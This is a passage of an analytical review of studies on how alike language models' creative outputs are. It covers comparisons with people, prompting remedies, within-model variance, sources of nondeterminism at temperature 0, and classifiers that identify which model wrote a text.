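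A more demanding baseline uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues built these pairs from the original answers in two ways. For 50 prompts, they clustered the answers by their embeddings and then paired answers from different clusters. Because this method uses the same embeddings to define the ideas and to score their similarity, they also had Claude read the answers to 15 of the prompts and sort them by idea.

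| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to Claude | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | not given | 81% | 61% |

Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas exceed the threshold that Jiang and colleagues took as a sign of convergence. Pairs in general exceed it 1.9 to 3.1 times as often, so there is still an effect. The score is only a modest guide to whether a single pair shares an idea. Given one pair that shares an idea and one that does not, the pair that shares an idea scores higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

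This correction makes the score less trustworthy, but we can learn little from it about how often models repeat an idea. The new baseline includes only pairs whose ideas differ, so it can't show how rare such pairs are. The counts of metaphors can show this, and they don't depend on the baseline chosen for the embeddings. Two of the 617 single-metaphor answers drawn at random have about a 73% chance of using the same comparison (the sum of each comparison's squared share).

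The baseline could also be too high. All the answers in it come from models, so if models write in a similar style, that style raises the baseline and hides part of the sameness. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers to unrelated prompts and found nearly identical similarity whether one model wrote both (0.111) or two different models did (0.109). This suggests that a model's individual style adds little to the similarity, but detecting a style that all the models share would require people's answers for comparison.

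The finding that the 50 most similar answers to a query come from about eight of the 25 models on average has a similar gap. Jiang and colleagues gave only the lower limit, which is one model if the models are fully distinct. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the upper limit by assuming that it makes no difference which model wrote an answer. In a random draw of 50 answers from 1,250, each model has about a 12.5% chance of being missing, so about 22 models (25 × 0.875) should appear. Eight is closer to the figure for fully distinct models, but nobody knows how many writers would appear among the 50 most similar answers if 25 people each answered 50 times.

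### Comparisons with people

The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time and goes back at least to Heraclitus. A model that uses it in 80% of its answers may have narrowed to one idea, or it may be reproducing what people write. If 80% of people also chose a river, the model would be no narrower than the writers it learned from. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on three prompts to find out, but discarded the results because they suspected that most of the paid participants had submitted text from language models.

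Two other research teams have compared models with people, on different tasks. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests: the Divergent Association Task, the Alternative Uses Task and Forward Flow. The Alternative Uses Task used a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. Forward Flow gives a starting word, such as "candle", and asks for up to 20 more, each the first to come to mind after the previous one. For the main analysis, they kept seven models, each from a different company, so that related models would not inflate the similarity.

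They embedded each participant's complete answer and took one minus the cosine similarity as the distance between two answers. They also calculated an effect size, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the spread within the groups:

d = (average for people − average for models) / pooled standard deviation

By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
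|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

All three effects are very large. Yet the usual automatic scoring rated the models' individual answers about as original as people's. The models scored slightly higher on Alternative Uses and clearly higher on Divergent Association, while people scored higher on Forward Flow. Seeing one answer from one model would give a reader no reason to suspect how closely the other models' answers resembled it.

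Format explains some of the gap between models and people. It can't explain the gap on the Divergent Association Task, where everyone gives ten nouns, but Alternative Uses allows more freedom, and models tended to write longer phrases than people. Wenger and Kenett changed the prompt until the lengths roughly matched, which made little difference. When they kept only one-word uses, however, the distances became 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, and the effect size fell from 2.2 to 1.1. That is still a large effect, and they conclude that the gap is one of substance. But the drop also supports the critics' point that shared format can account for a good part of a high similarity score.

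Some of the human participants may have used chatbots too, but that would have made the human answers more alike and the measured gap too small, so it can't explain the result. Wenger and Kenett also looked at data that other researchers had collected in person before language models were widely used, and people's answers varied about as much there.

The study's sample of models is a weaker point. Seven models form only 21 pairs for each test question, and each model is in six of them, so the pairs aren't independent and the tiny p-values Wenger and Kenett report overstate the certainty. The models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, also date from 2024. *We're Different, We're the Same* lists as a limitation that results on these tests don't prove that models are homogeneous whenever someone asks them to be creative. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative*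 (2026), reaches the same main conclusion as the earlier version.

Wenger and Kenett compared only answers from different models, so their study measures between-model similarity and says nothing about how much one model repeats itself. Wenger nevertheless draws a practical conclusion in Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*: people who hope that different models will take a creative project in different directions will be disappointed. One can test this against the averages that Schaeffer and colleagues published for their 12 topics. The average distance is 0.191 among one model's answers and 0.341 in the pool of all 15 models. One in 15 pairs in the pool comes from a single model, so the average distance d between answers from different models satisfies

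0.341 = (1/15) × 0.191 + (14/15) × d

which gives about 0.35. That corresponds to a similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.805 within one model. Changing models therefore does bring more variety than asking the same model again, although some of the difference is only between models that answer with menus and models that don't. Wenger's advice to brainstorm with a varied group of people instead is still consistent with her data, because people's answers lay further apart than those of the different models.

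### Stories by people and by models

Thennal D K and Hatzel made a similar comparison for stories. For each of the 44 Reddit premises, they had two stories by each of their ten models and two by different human authors. They chose human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. They used only pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the second author was unlikely to have borrowed from the first. Counting people as an eleventh source, they had 53,240 triplets of a reference story and two candidates.

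When a model had written the reference, a human story was closer to it than a model's story in only 9 to 17% of comparisons, as one would expect if models and people wrote differently. The more informative result is that when a person had written the reference, the other human author's story was closer in only 30.8% of comparisons, so a person's story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's.

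A model that always writes the same story can still match a human story more closely than another human story does. Suppose human stories are scattered independently around an average story, at a mean squared distance of σ² from it. Two human stories are then separated by a mean squared distance of 2σ². If the model always writes the average story, its mean squared distance from a human story is only σ², so it will usually be the closer match. Real stories are not points with a neat average, but Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret their results for the strongest models in much this way, suggesting that the models come close to individual human stories but lack the differences between them.

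The results for groups of models fit this reading. When people were compared with the four strongest models, GPT-5 judged the other human story closer to the human reference in only 6.8% of the judgments where it reported maximum confidence. With three small Olmo models instead, it did so half the time. The Olmo stories were so unlike the human ones that a human reference had no more in common with them than with the other person's story.

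Only two people, one in India and one in Nigeria, checked the stories by hand. Both judged the same 100 triplets, and they agreed on 86%. When the reference was a human story, they chose the model's story over the other human story in 73% of judgments, but these covered only 11 triplets, so the 30.8% rests mainly on automatic scoring. The evidence that models resemble each other is firmer. In 28 triplets with a model's story as the reference, the annotators chose another model's story over a human one 91% of the time.

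These two comparisons make it hard to argue that models only seem narrow because nobody has checked how varied people are. On short tests and short stories, models are much more alike than people are. But neither team used the requests from *Artificial Hivemind* or asked people for a metaphor about time. We still don't know what share of human writers would choose a river, or how large the gap is on most of what users request.

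### Whether the remedy has to come from training

Jiang and colleagues tried one remedy, min-p sampling, which removes tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. Most of the similarity persisted, and they concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is not evidence that others would fail, and that Jiang and colleagues never showed that any change in training would help. They also doubt that min-p increases variety at all. Schaeffer was the lead author of an earlier reanalysis, which found no advantage for min-p in the human ratings its inventors had collected.

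To test a cheap alternative, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request in five ways and repeated the experiment on the same models and topics. The most effective version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery and for avoiding clichés. It raised the average distance in the pool from 0.341 to 0.443. They also counted the directions over which the embeddings spread, using the participation ratio

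(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance in direction i. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is k. Under the poet prompt it rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The answers were about a quarter shorter than under the plain prompt, so extra length cannot explain the gain.

It is less clear whether the models had more ideas. Among the answers that Claude could assign to a recurring idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that chance could easily produce. The share of answers that fitted no recurring idea rose from 20% to roughly 40%, but these could be original thoughts or noise. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rate the quality of the answers.

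The poet prompt made each model's answers more varied, but it did not clearly make the models differ more from one another. Their typical answers stayed about as close together as before. The average distance between them increased for only one of the twelve topics, although measures that count directions showed a modest increase. *IDEAFix* (2026), which tests prompts meant to free models from obvious ideas, likewise reports that individual ideas became more novel but remained similar across models.

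Wenger and Kenett also tried changing the system prompt, the instruction a model receives before the user's request. They told the models to be as original and bold as possible and promised $200 for the highest score. The average distance between the models on Alternative Uses rose from 0.459 to 0.576. This closed about 42% of the gap to the human figure of 0.738, though they describe the gain as slight. Telling the models to be bland and "soulless" also raised the distance, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from any change to the standard instruction, whether or not it asks for creativity.

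The remedies that Thennal D K and Hatzel tried on stories helped much less. They had models take turns writing about a premise, showed each one all the stories written so far, and asked for a story as different as possible. Each model's stories became less similar to each other, but the stories from all the models taken together remained much closer to each other than to human stories. The researchers also varied temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 and top-p from 0.85 to 1.0 on three versions of a small Olmo model. Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature mattered only for the version that had supervised fine-tuning but no later training. That version's second story was judged closer to its first than a rival story was 99% of the time at the lowest temperature and 77% at the highest. An automatic judge that agreed with people on 77% of a test set made all these comparisons.

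These results conflict less than they seem to. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a new prompt made answers more varied than the old one did. Thennal D K and Hatzel tested which of two stories is closer to a third, and a model's stories can become more varied without changing that result, as long as human stories are still further away. The claim that only training can help lacks support, because prompts can make the output more varied, but nobody has yet shown that they can make it as varied as people's work.

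### What the two descriptions predict

Two clusters and one dominant answer lead to different forecasts, even though a model with either pattern would be repetitive. The table compares an invented collection, in which 70% of metaphors about time use a river and 30% a weaver, with the 617 single-metaphor answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected. The forecasts are inferences from their counts and assume that each new answer comes at random from the same mix of models.

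| | Invented: river 70%, weaver 30% | The 617 single-metaphor answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of comparisons | 1.84 | 1.86 |
| The guess "river" is right | 70% | 85% |
| Two answers use the same comparison | 58% | 73% |
| An answer uses neither a river nor a weaver | 0% | 11% |
| At least one of ten answers does so | 0% | 69% |

The effective numbers are almost equal, but someone who believes in two clusters will expect the river too rarely and a weaver far too often, since only 4% of the single-metaphor answers use a weaver. They will also rule out any other metaphor, and in ten answers they will probably be wrong about that at least once. Someone who expects one dominant answer and a tail of rarer ones can predict the river with more confidence and still allow for other metaphors, but can't say what those will be.

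A user can also find less common metaphors by asking repeatedly, since the model sometimes produces them. With the shares in the right-hand column, ten requests yield on average one or two metaphors without a river, and the user can keep those and discard the rest. Asking again would never yield a third image if the model could produce only rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point about prompts, which can make alternatives more common if the model already produces them.

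The topic matters as much as the shape. The most common idea appears in two out of three answers for metaphors about time, but in fewer than one in four for metaphors about nature, so a forecast based on the time metaphors would do badly on the nature ones.

The pooled shares may also mislead anyone who wants to predict what a particular model will write. A river share of 85% could mean that every model occasionally writes about something else, or that most models never do and a few often do. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test which is true. A model that always writes about rivers would be as predictable on the tenth request as on the first, but only repeated samples from a model can show whether it does.

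## The case that one answer is a poor guide to the next

Schaeffer and colleagues pooled metaphors from 15 models, so their results don't show how much one model's answers differ. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave each of their models the same prompt 100 times. They conclude that a single answer is weak evidence about a model or a prompt, because the next one might score quite differently. Their conclusion is about how original the answers are and how many ideas they contain, so it is compatible with the repetition of names and images described earlier. One of the models they tested, Gemma 3 27B, repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs.

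### Twelve models and a plastic bottle

The researchers used the Alternative Uses Task with one object, a plastic bottle. In December 2025 they sent ten prompts to twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, using each provider's default settings. The 12,000 answers contained more than half a million ideas.

The baseline prompt asks for "all kinds of things you could do with a plastic bottle". Five prompts each try a different strategy: an example, cues to think across fields such as art and survival, a warning against generic ideas, an instruction to think step by step, and a creative persona. The other four change only the wording, format, order of information or spelling.

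An automated system rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and an answer's score was the average of its ideas' ratings. The prompts did not fix the number of ideas, so fluency is informative here too.

To separate the sources of variation, Haase and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model:

Y_mpr = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε_mpr

Y_mpr is the score of answer number r from model m to prompt p. The other terms are easiest to follow with an example, here Grok 4.1 with the persona prompt, using simple averages:

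- μ is the average over all models and prompts, about 3.62.
- α_m is how far a model's average lies from μ. Grok averages 3.72 across the ten prompts, so its α is about +0.10.
- β_p is the same for a prompt. The persona prompt averages 3.89 across the twelve models, so its β is about +0.27.
- (αβ)_mp is the interaction, or how much better or worse a model does with a prompt than α and β together imply. They imply 3.99 for Grok, but its 100 persona answers averaged 4.39, so the interaction is about +0.40.
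- ε_mpr is how far one particular answer lies from that 4.39. Its standard deviation in this case is 0.15.

The method treats the last four terms as random draws with a mean of zero and estimates the variance of each. These variances add up to the total, so each source has a share:

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
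| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07% | about 11% (the remainder) |
| Within one model and prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Haase and colleagues emphasise the bottom row. They argue that many published comparisons of prompts or models use only one answer per prompt, so their results may reflect sampling noise.

### How far off a forecast would be

The same table supports the opposite view. The model, the prompt and their interaction account for about 89% of the variance in originality. A forecast's typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained share, so someone who knows the model and the prompt, and has seen enough earlier answers to know their average, makes errors about a third as large (√0.1056 ≈ 0.32) as someone who knows neither. For the number of ideas, the same knowledge reduces the error by less than half (√0.337 ≈ 0.58).

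The differences in originality are small in absolute terms. The standard deviations that Haase and colleagues publish for the 120 combinations of model and prompt range from 0.03 to 0.19 on the five-point scale, so a forecast of the next answer's score would usually be off by less than 0.2 points. This holds even when the text is new. Almost all of GPT 5.1's ideas (99.5%) were unique as exact strings, but the originality of its baseline answers had a standard deviation of only 0.06.

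Much of this stability comes from averaging. With the baseline prompt, Claude listed about 45 uses per answer, and its scores also had a standard deviation of 0.06. If the scores of single ideas varied independently, their standard deviation would be about 0.06 × √45, or 0.4. A user who wants one good idea rather than a good list would then see much more variation than they would expect from the 10.56% figure.

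The 33.70% for the number of ideas mostly reflects four models. With the baseline prompt, GPT 5.1 listed 216 uses on average, with a standard deviation of 132, while Gemini listed 13, with a standard deviation of 3. Squaring and summing the published standard deviations shows that GPT 5.1 contributes about 61% of the within-model variance, two versions of Qwen 3 another 32%, and GPT 5.2 about 5%. The other eight models together contribute little more than 1%. This is partly because they write shorter lists, but their standard deviations are also mostly less than 30% of their averages.

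All the shares also depend on which models and prompts the researchers chose. The four minor rewordings hardly changed originality, so most of the 36.43% comes from prompts designed to make a difference. If the study had included only the baseline and the minor rewordings, the variance between the prompts' averages would have been about 0.004 instead of 0.030, and the within-model share would have been larger even though the answers were the same. The narrow confidence interval for that share, 9.96 to 10.94%, does not account for this because Haase and colleagues resampled answers, not models or prompts. For a user who always sends one prompt to one model, the within-model share is 100% by definition, however similar the answers are.

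A single answer is least reliable for ranking two models when their average scores are close. With the baseline prompt, Grok averages 3.52 and Claude 3.50. If the scores are normally distributed, comparing one answer from each would put Claude ahead about 43% of the time, and comparing the averages of 50 answers from each would put it ahead about 10% of the time. Gemini averages 4.03, and one answer would nearly always be enough to place it above either.

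Haase and colleagues also suggest that a dissatisfied user may get a better result by sending the same prompt again. This would improve the average originality of a list only slightly. The best of ten answers is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.09 points for Claude's baseline answers, while switching Claude to the persona prompt gained 0.76 points.

These results come from one object and one automatic scorer, which tended to give longer ideas higher scores. Gemini still ranked first after the researchers adjusted for length. They expect variation within a model to matter in other open-ended tasks too, though its share of the total variation would differ. They also note that the variation they attribute to sampling may include the effects of changes in server load or model updates while they were collecting answers.

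### The creative persona

The persona prompt, which begins "You are the most creative person on the planet," produced the highest average originality of the ten prompts, narrowly ahead of the prompt with cues to think across fields. The table gives the averages for four models, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Originality, baseline | Originality, persona | Ideas, baseline | Ideas, persona |
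|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.50 (0.06) | 4.26 (0.11) | 45 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 | 3.52 (0.09) | 4.39 (0.15) | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.03 (0.10) | 4.34 (0.08) | 13 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.39 (0.07) | 3.51 (0.14) | 19 | 14 |

Haase and colleagues argue that, paradoxically, the prompts that bring out the most originality also make the output less predictable. Their main figure is the variance between the models' averages, which was 0.112 with the persona prompt and 0.037 with the baseline. But this shows that the models responded to the persona to different degrees, which makes forecasting harder only for someone who doesn't know which model is answering.

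The spread within each model is more relevant, and it increased for all but two of the twelve models (Gemini and one version of Qwen). Shorter lists explain some of the increase, because an average over fewer ideas varies more. Claude went from 45 ideas to 15, which by itself would raise a standard deviation of 0.06 to about 0.10, close to the 0.11 observed. For Llama the same calculation gives 0.08, well short of the observed 0.14, so the persona must also have made its answers less uniform in some other way. Claude's persona answers are less uniform than its baseline answers but still reliably more original, since the gain in originality is about seven times the new standard deviation.

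The contrast between Gemini and Grok also reflects variation across prompts more than variation across samples. Haase and colleagues ranked the twelve models on each of ten prompts and calculated the variance of each model's ranks. Gemini always came first or second, and its variance was 0.18. Grok's was 8.32, as it came first on the persona prompt and eleventh on the prompt to think step by step. That eleventh place accounts for more than half of Grok's variance, though Grok scored only 0.14 points below the fifth-place model on that prompt.

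From this they infer that a few samples may be enough to judge Gemini, while judging Grok from a single sample carries a high risk of error. Yet the two models varied about equally on a given prompt, with standard deviations averaging 0.10 for Gemini and 0.09 for Grok. Gemini's rank is stable because it leads most other models by a wide margin. More samples from one prompt would not reveal Grok's weakness on another, so an evaluator would need to test more prompts.

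Grok's best answers are also less exceptional than they seem. It wrote 66 of the answers in the most original 1%, 5.5 times as many as expected by chance, and Haase and colleagues write that its overall average hides these high scores. But an answer had to score at least 4.36 to be in the top 1%, and Grok averaged 4.39 with the persona prompt, so a typical Grok answer to that prompt would have qualified.

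### Ten words instead of a list of uses

An earlier study found more variation within models. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta gave 14 models the Divergent Association Task 100 times each in February 2025. Compared with the scores of 8,907 people, the models' scores ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th.

| | Average percentile | Standard deviation | Lists below the human median |
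|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 8 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 13 | 4 of 100 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 14 | 6 of 100 |
| Mistral Nemo | 49 | 20 | 45 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 17 | 67 of 100 |

One list from Mistral Nemo is almost useless for judging whether the model does better than a typical person, whereas any one of Llama's 100 lists would have led to the right conclusion.

The standard deviations for all 14 models imply that about 44% of the variance in percentiles lies within models. The comparable share for the plastic bottle test is about 15%, using only the baseline prompt. The tests and the models differ, so no single cause can explain the gap, but the scoring probably contributes. A score on the word test depends on only seven words, while many bottle scores average over dozens of ideas. Percentiles also magnify small differences near the middle of the human range,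 where many people have similar scores. GPT-4o's raw scores averaged 77.34 with a standard deviation of only 2.92, which became 17 points when converted to percentiles. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta report that their findings also hold for the raw scores.

A small change to the prompt sometimes affected scores more than sampling did. One version of the prompt named the Divergent Association Task, and the other gave the same rules without the name. Without the name, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell from the 78th percentile to the 49th, while GPT-4.5's fell only from the 75th to the 71st. Someone who used 100 of Claude's answers to one version to predict its average on the other would have been badly wrong.

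The same researchers also asked the models for alternative uses for common objects. Each model's best answer scored about 25 percentile points above its worst. But only three of the 1,061 answers reached the top 10% of human scores, so a forecast that the next answer would fall short would have been right 99.7% of the time.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

Both studies used the providers' default settings, which normally include random sampling. Setting the temperature to 0 removes that sampling, but in the Feynman test described earlier, Thinking Machines still got 80 different texts from 1,000 identical requests. Anthropic's *Method*, a documentation page for developers, likewise warns that results "will not be fully deterministic" at that setting.

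Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines traces the changes in order to the batch size, the number of requests processed together. It disputes the common explanation that the many cores of a graphics processor finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor and got exactly the same result every time. In a large batch, each core can calculate a whole sum for one request. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the partial results. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy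 the server is. The server would produce the same output if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no user controls what other people send.

The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines had to rewrite normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. In attention, for example, the new routine uses blocks of up to 256 tokens, so it divides 1,000 earlier tokens into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. The usual method uses as many blocks as are needed to keep the cores busy, perhaps four of 250, and the number of blocks can change with the load.

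Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted this approach, but *LLM-42* (2026) describes it as a poor fit for real services because it slows them down so much. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method that keeps the layout of a protected request fixed while the other requests in its batch change. In its tests, one version took less than 1% longer than standard batching and ran more than twice as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode. The guarantee holds only while the hardware, software and batch size stay the same.

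Qi and colleagues also found that the batch is not the only cause. They ran a single prompt repeatedly on an Nvidia H100 processor, with no other requests in the batch, and still got two or three different texts. In one case, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, which was enough to put another token first. The variation stopped when they turned off one of Nvidia's attention routines. Thinking Machines' claim that the calculation is deterministic for a fixed set of requests therefore doesn't hold for every software configuration.

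These tiny errors matter most where the model's scores leave more than one plausible next token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on several types of processor and measured how much the token probabilities changed between runs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Fu and colleagues add that these shifts also affect sampling at higher temperatures, because the software draws tokens using the shifted probabilities. Creative prompts probably produce more mid-range probabilities than factual questions do, so repeated answers to them should diverge sooner, but the study used exam questions and did not test this.

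Two texts can differ in wording and still contain the same idea. In the Feynman test, the texts first diverged over two correct ways of naming his birthplace. But some differences have larger consequences. Qi and colleagues cite a test of 188 requests that required the model to call a software function, where changing the batch altered the call for two requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. None of these researchers measured how often the central idea of a story or metaphor changes at temperature 0.

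Users cannot set some newer models to temperature 0. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature, top-p and top-k settings.

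## The case that each model keeps its own habits beneath changing text

A model's answers to one prompt can differ in nearly every sentence and still share habits, such as a typical length, a typical opening or frequent bold type. Several research teams argue that these habits are more stable than the text and differ enough between models to identify which one wrote an answer. If so, someone who knows the model can predict something about how its next answer will look, even on a subject it has never written about.

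### Identifying the model from one answer

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested whether a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes, could tell five assistants apart. They collected 11,000 answers to the same prompts from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained the classifier on 10,000 answers per assistant, then had it name the writer of each remaining answer. It was right 97.1% of the time. If all five assistants had the same output distribution, it could have done no better than chance, which is 20%.

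The prompts came from a broad collection of dialogues and instructions, so the result covers general chat as well as creative requests. It also doesn't depend on that collection. Sun and colleagues tested the classifier on four smaller open models, which it told apart 96.3% of the time. When they trained it on one set of prompts and tested it on another, accuracy stayed between 88% and 99%, including on requests from real users.

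Length and layout are obvious clues to which model wrote an answer, so the researchers also told the four models either to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words or to use plain text without lists or bold type. The classifier's accuracy fell only to 93.0% with the length limit and 91.4% with plain text. Sampling settings were barely detectable. When the classifier had to identify which of two sampling methods had produced a Llama model's answer, it was right between 50% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

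Related models are harder to tell apart. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% by chance.

A classifier can tell models apart accurately even if they write similarly, because it can combine many small differences that no reader would notice. Suppose an answer contains 100 independent cues, each of which points to the right one of two models only 60% of the time. The majority of the cues will point to the right model about 98% of the time. Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training and made the classifier assign Grok's answers to one of the other models. It attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT, so Grok's answers, though recognisable, were still much like ChatGPT's.

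### What gives a model away

Sun and colleagues removed or rewrote parts of the answers and retrained the classifier on each version to find out what it relied on. The table gives its accuracy for the five assistants.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| The words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
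| Only the formatting, with all text blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Vocabulary alone is nearly enough to identify which model wrote a text, and many of the most useful words and phrases carry little content. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and" and "of" less than the others. Identifying the model from only the first token of an answer was about 50% accurate.

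But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because a paraphrase replaces many of the words and a Chinese translation replaces all of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models also differ in meaning. But a translation also preserves the choice and order of points and the amount of detail, any of which could identify the model even if the models didn't differ in opinion or imagination. Summaries remove most of the detail, and accuracy dropped to 58.1% on them, which supports this explanation. When Sun and colleagues had a language model describe the differences between ChatGPT and Claude, it described ChatGPT's answers as detailed and Claude's as concise.

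The habits can also pass from one model to another. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on answers by Llama and another on answers by Gemma, and a classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy was 59.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Writing habits can therefore come from the training examples as much as from the model.

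### Habits of plot

We can learn little about what happens in a model's stories from its preference for "certainly". In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) looked for habits in the storytelling itself. They derived 10,272 prompts from published short stories and had five models write a story for each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash also answered 304 set questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time and whether the protagonist's choices resolve the plot.

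Russell and colleagues left out all questions about style and trained a classifier on the answers to the remaining 257. It chose among the five models and the human author, and correctly identified the source of 68.4% of stories it had not seen, compared with 16.7% by chance. Of the models, it recognised Claude and GPT best, and it often confused Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi with one another.

Events escalate less in Claude's stories than in those from any other source. GPT uses gossip or rumour to drive the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44 to 55% for the other sources. Gemini's stories have a bleak and oppressive setting 88% of the time. Russell and colleagues found no distinctive habits in Kimi's stories.

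The models have their own habits but also share a general style. Measured on the story features, the typical stories of two models were 4.3 units apart on average, while those of a model and the human authors were 6.6 units apart. This fits with the stock names and settings described earlier, because several models can write about a lighthouse keeper and still pace the story differently.

Language models did nearly all the reading. GPT-5.1 proposed the questions, and Gemini answered them for every story, including its own. People who checked 240 of these answers mostly agreed with them. Each model wrote only one story per prompt, so the study shows habits that recur across prompts but can't show how much a model's stories would vary if it received the same prompt again.

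### What embedding similarity misses

Most claims that models write alike rely on embedding similarity, which does not separate content from style. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures, including embedding similarity, in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. The others include vocabulary, grammar, length, use of headers and lists, emotional tone, and whether an answer opens or closes with a stock phrase such as "Sure!" or "I hope this helps".

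Qiu and colleagues first checked what the embedding score corresponds to. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers to prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, with three people rating each pair. They judged overall similarity first, and meaning and form separately a day later. The researchers then compared the ratings with each measure using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

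Embedding similarity correlated with judged meaning at 0.417. Its correlation with judged form was only 0.140, which could be due to chance. Matching each sentence to the closest one in the other answer gave a measure that correlated better with judged meaning (0.606). Judged form correlated with visible features such as the use of lists (0.590). Two answers explaining what a "linear graph" is had an embedding similarity of 0.852, although in one the endpoints have a single connection and in the other every point has two. The raters gave this pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

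The study's design probably lowered some of these figures. Qiu and colleagues edited some answers to change their form while keeping their meaning, which weakens any link between form and a measure of content. The raters also often disagreed about meaning. But the sentence-matching measure was judged against the same noisy ratings, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why whole-answer embeddings did worse. With only 90 pairs, the size of the gap between the two measures is uncertain.

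### The normalised score

Qiu and colleagues then collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts. The 25 measures have different units, so a distance of 0.1 on one may be large and on another small. To compare them, the researchers calculated three average distances for every measure. D_intra is the distance between two answers from the same model to the same prompt, D_inter is the distance between answers from different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between two answers drawn at random from the whole collection. The normalised score is

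N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

It is 1 if a different model's answer is as close as another answer from the same model, and 0 if it is no closer than a random one. For embedding similarity, expressed as a distance, the calculation is

N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794

which is about 0.91, or 0.905 in the published table, the highest of the 25 scores. Here are five of the measures:

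| Distance in | Same model, same prompt | Different models, same prompt | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Closest-matching sentences | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Exact word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

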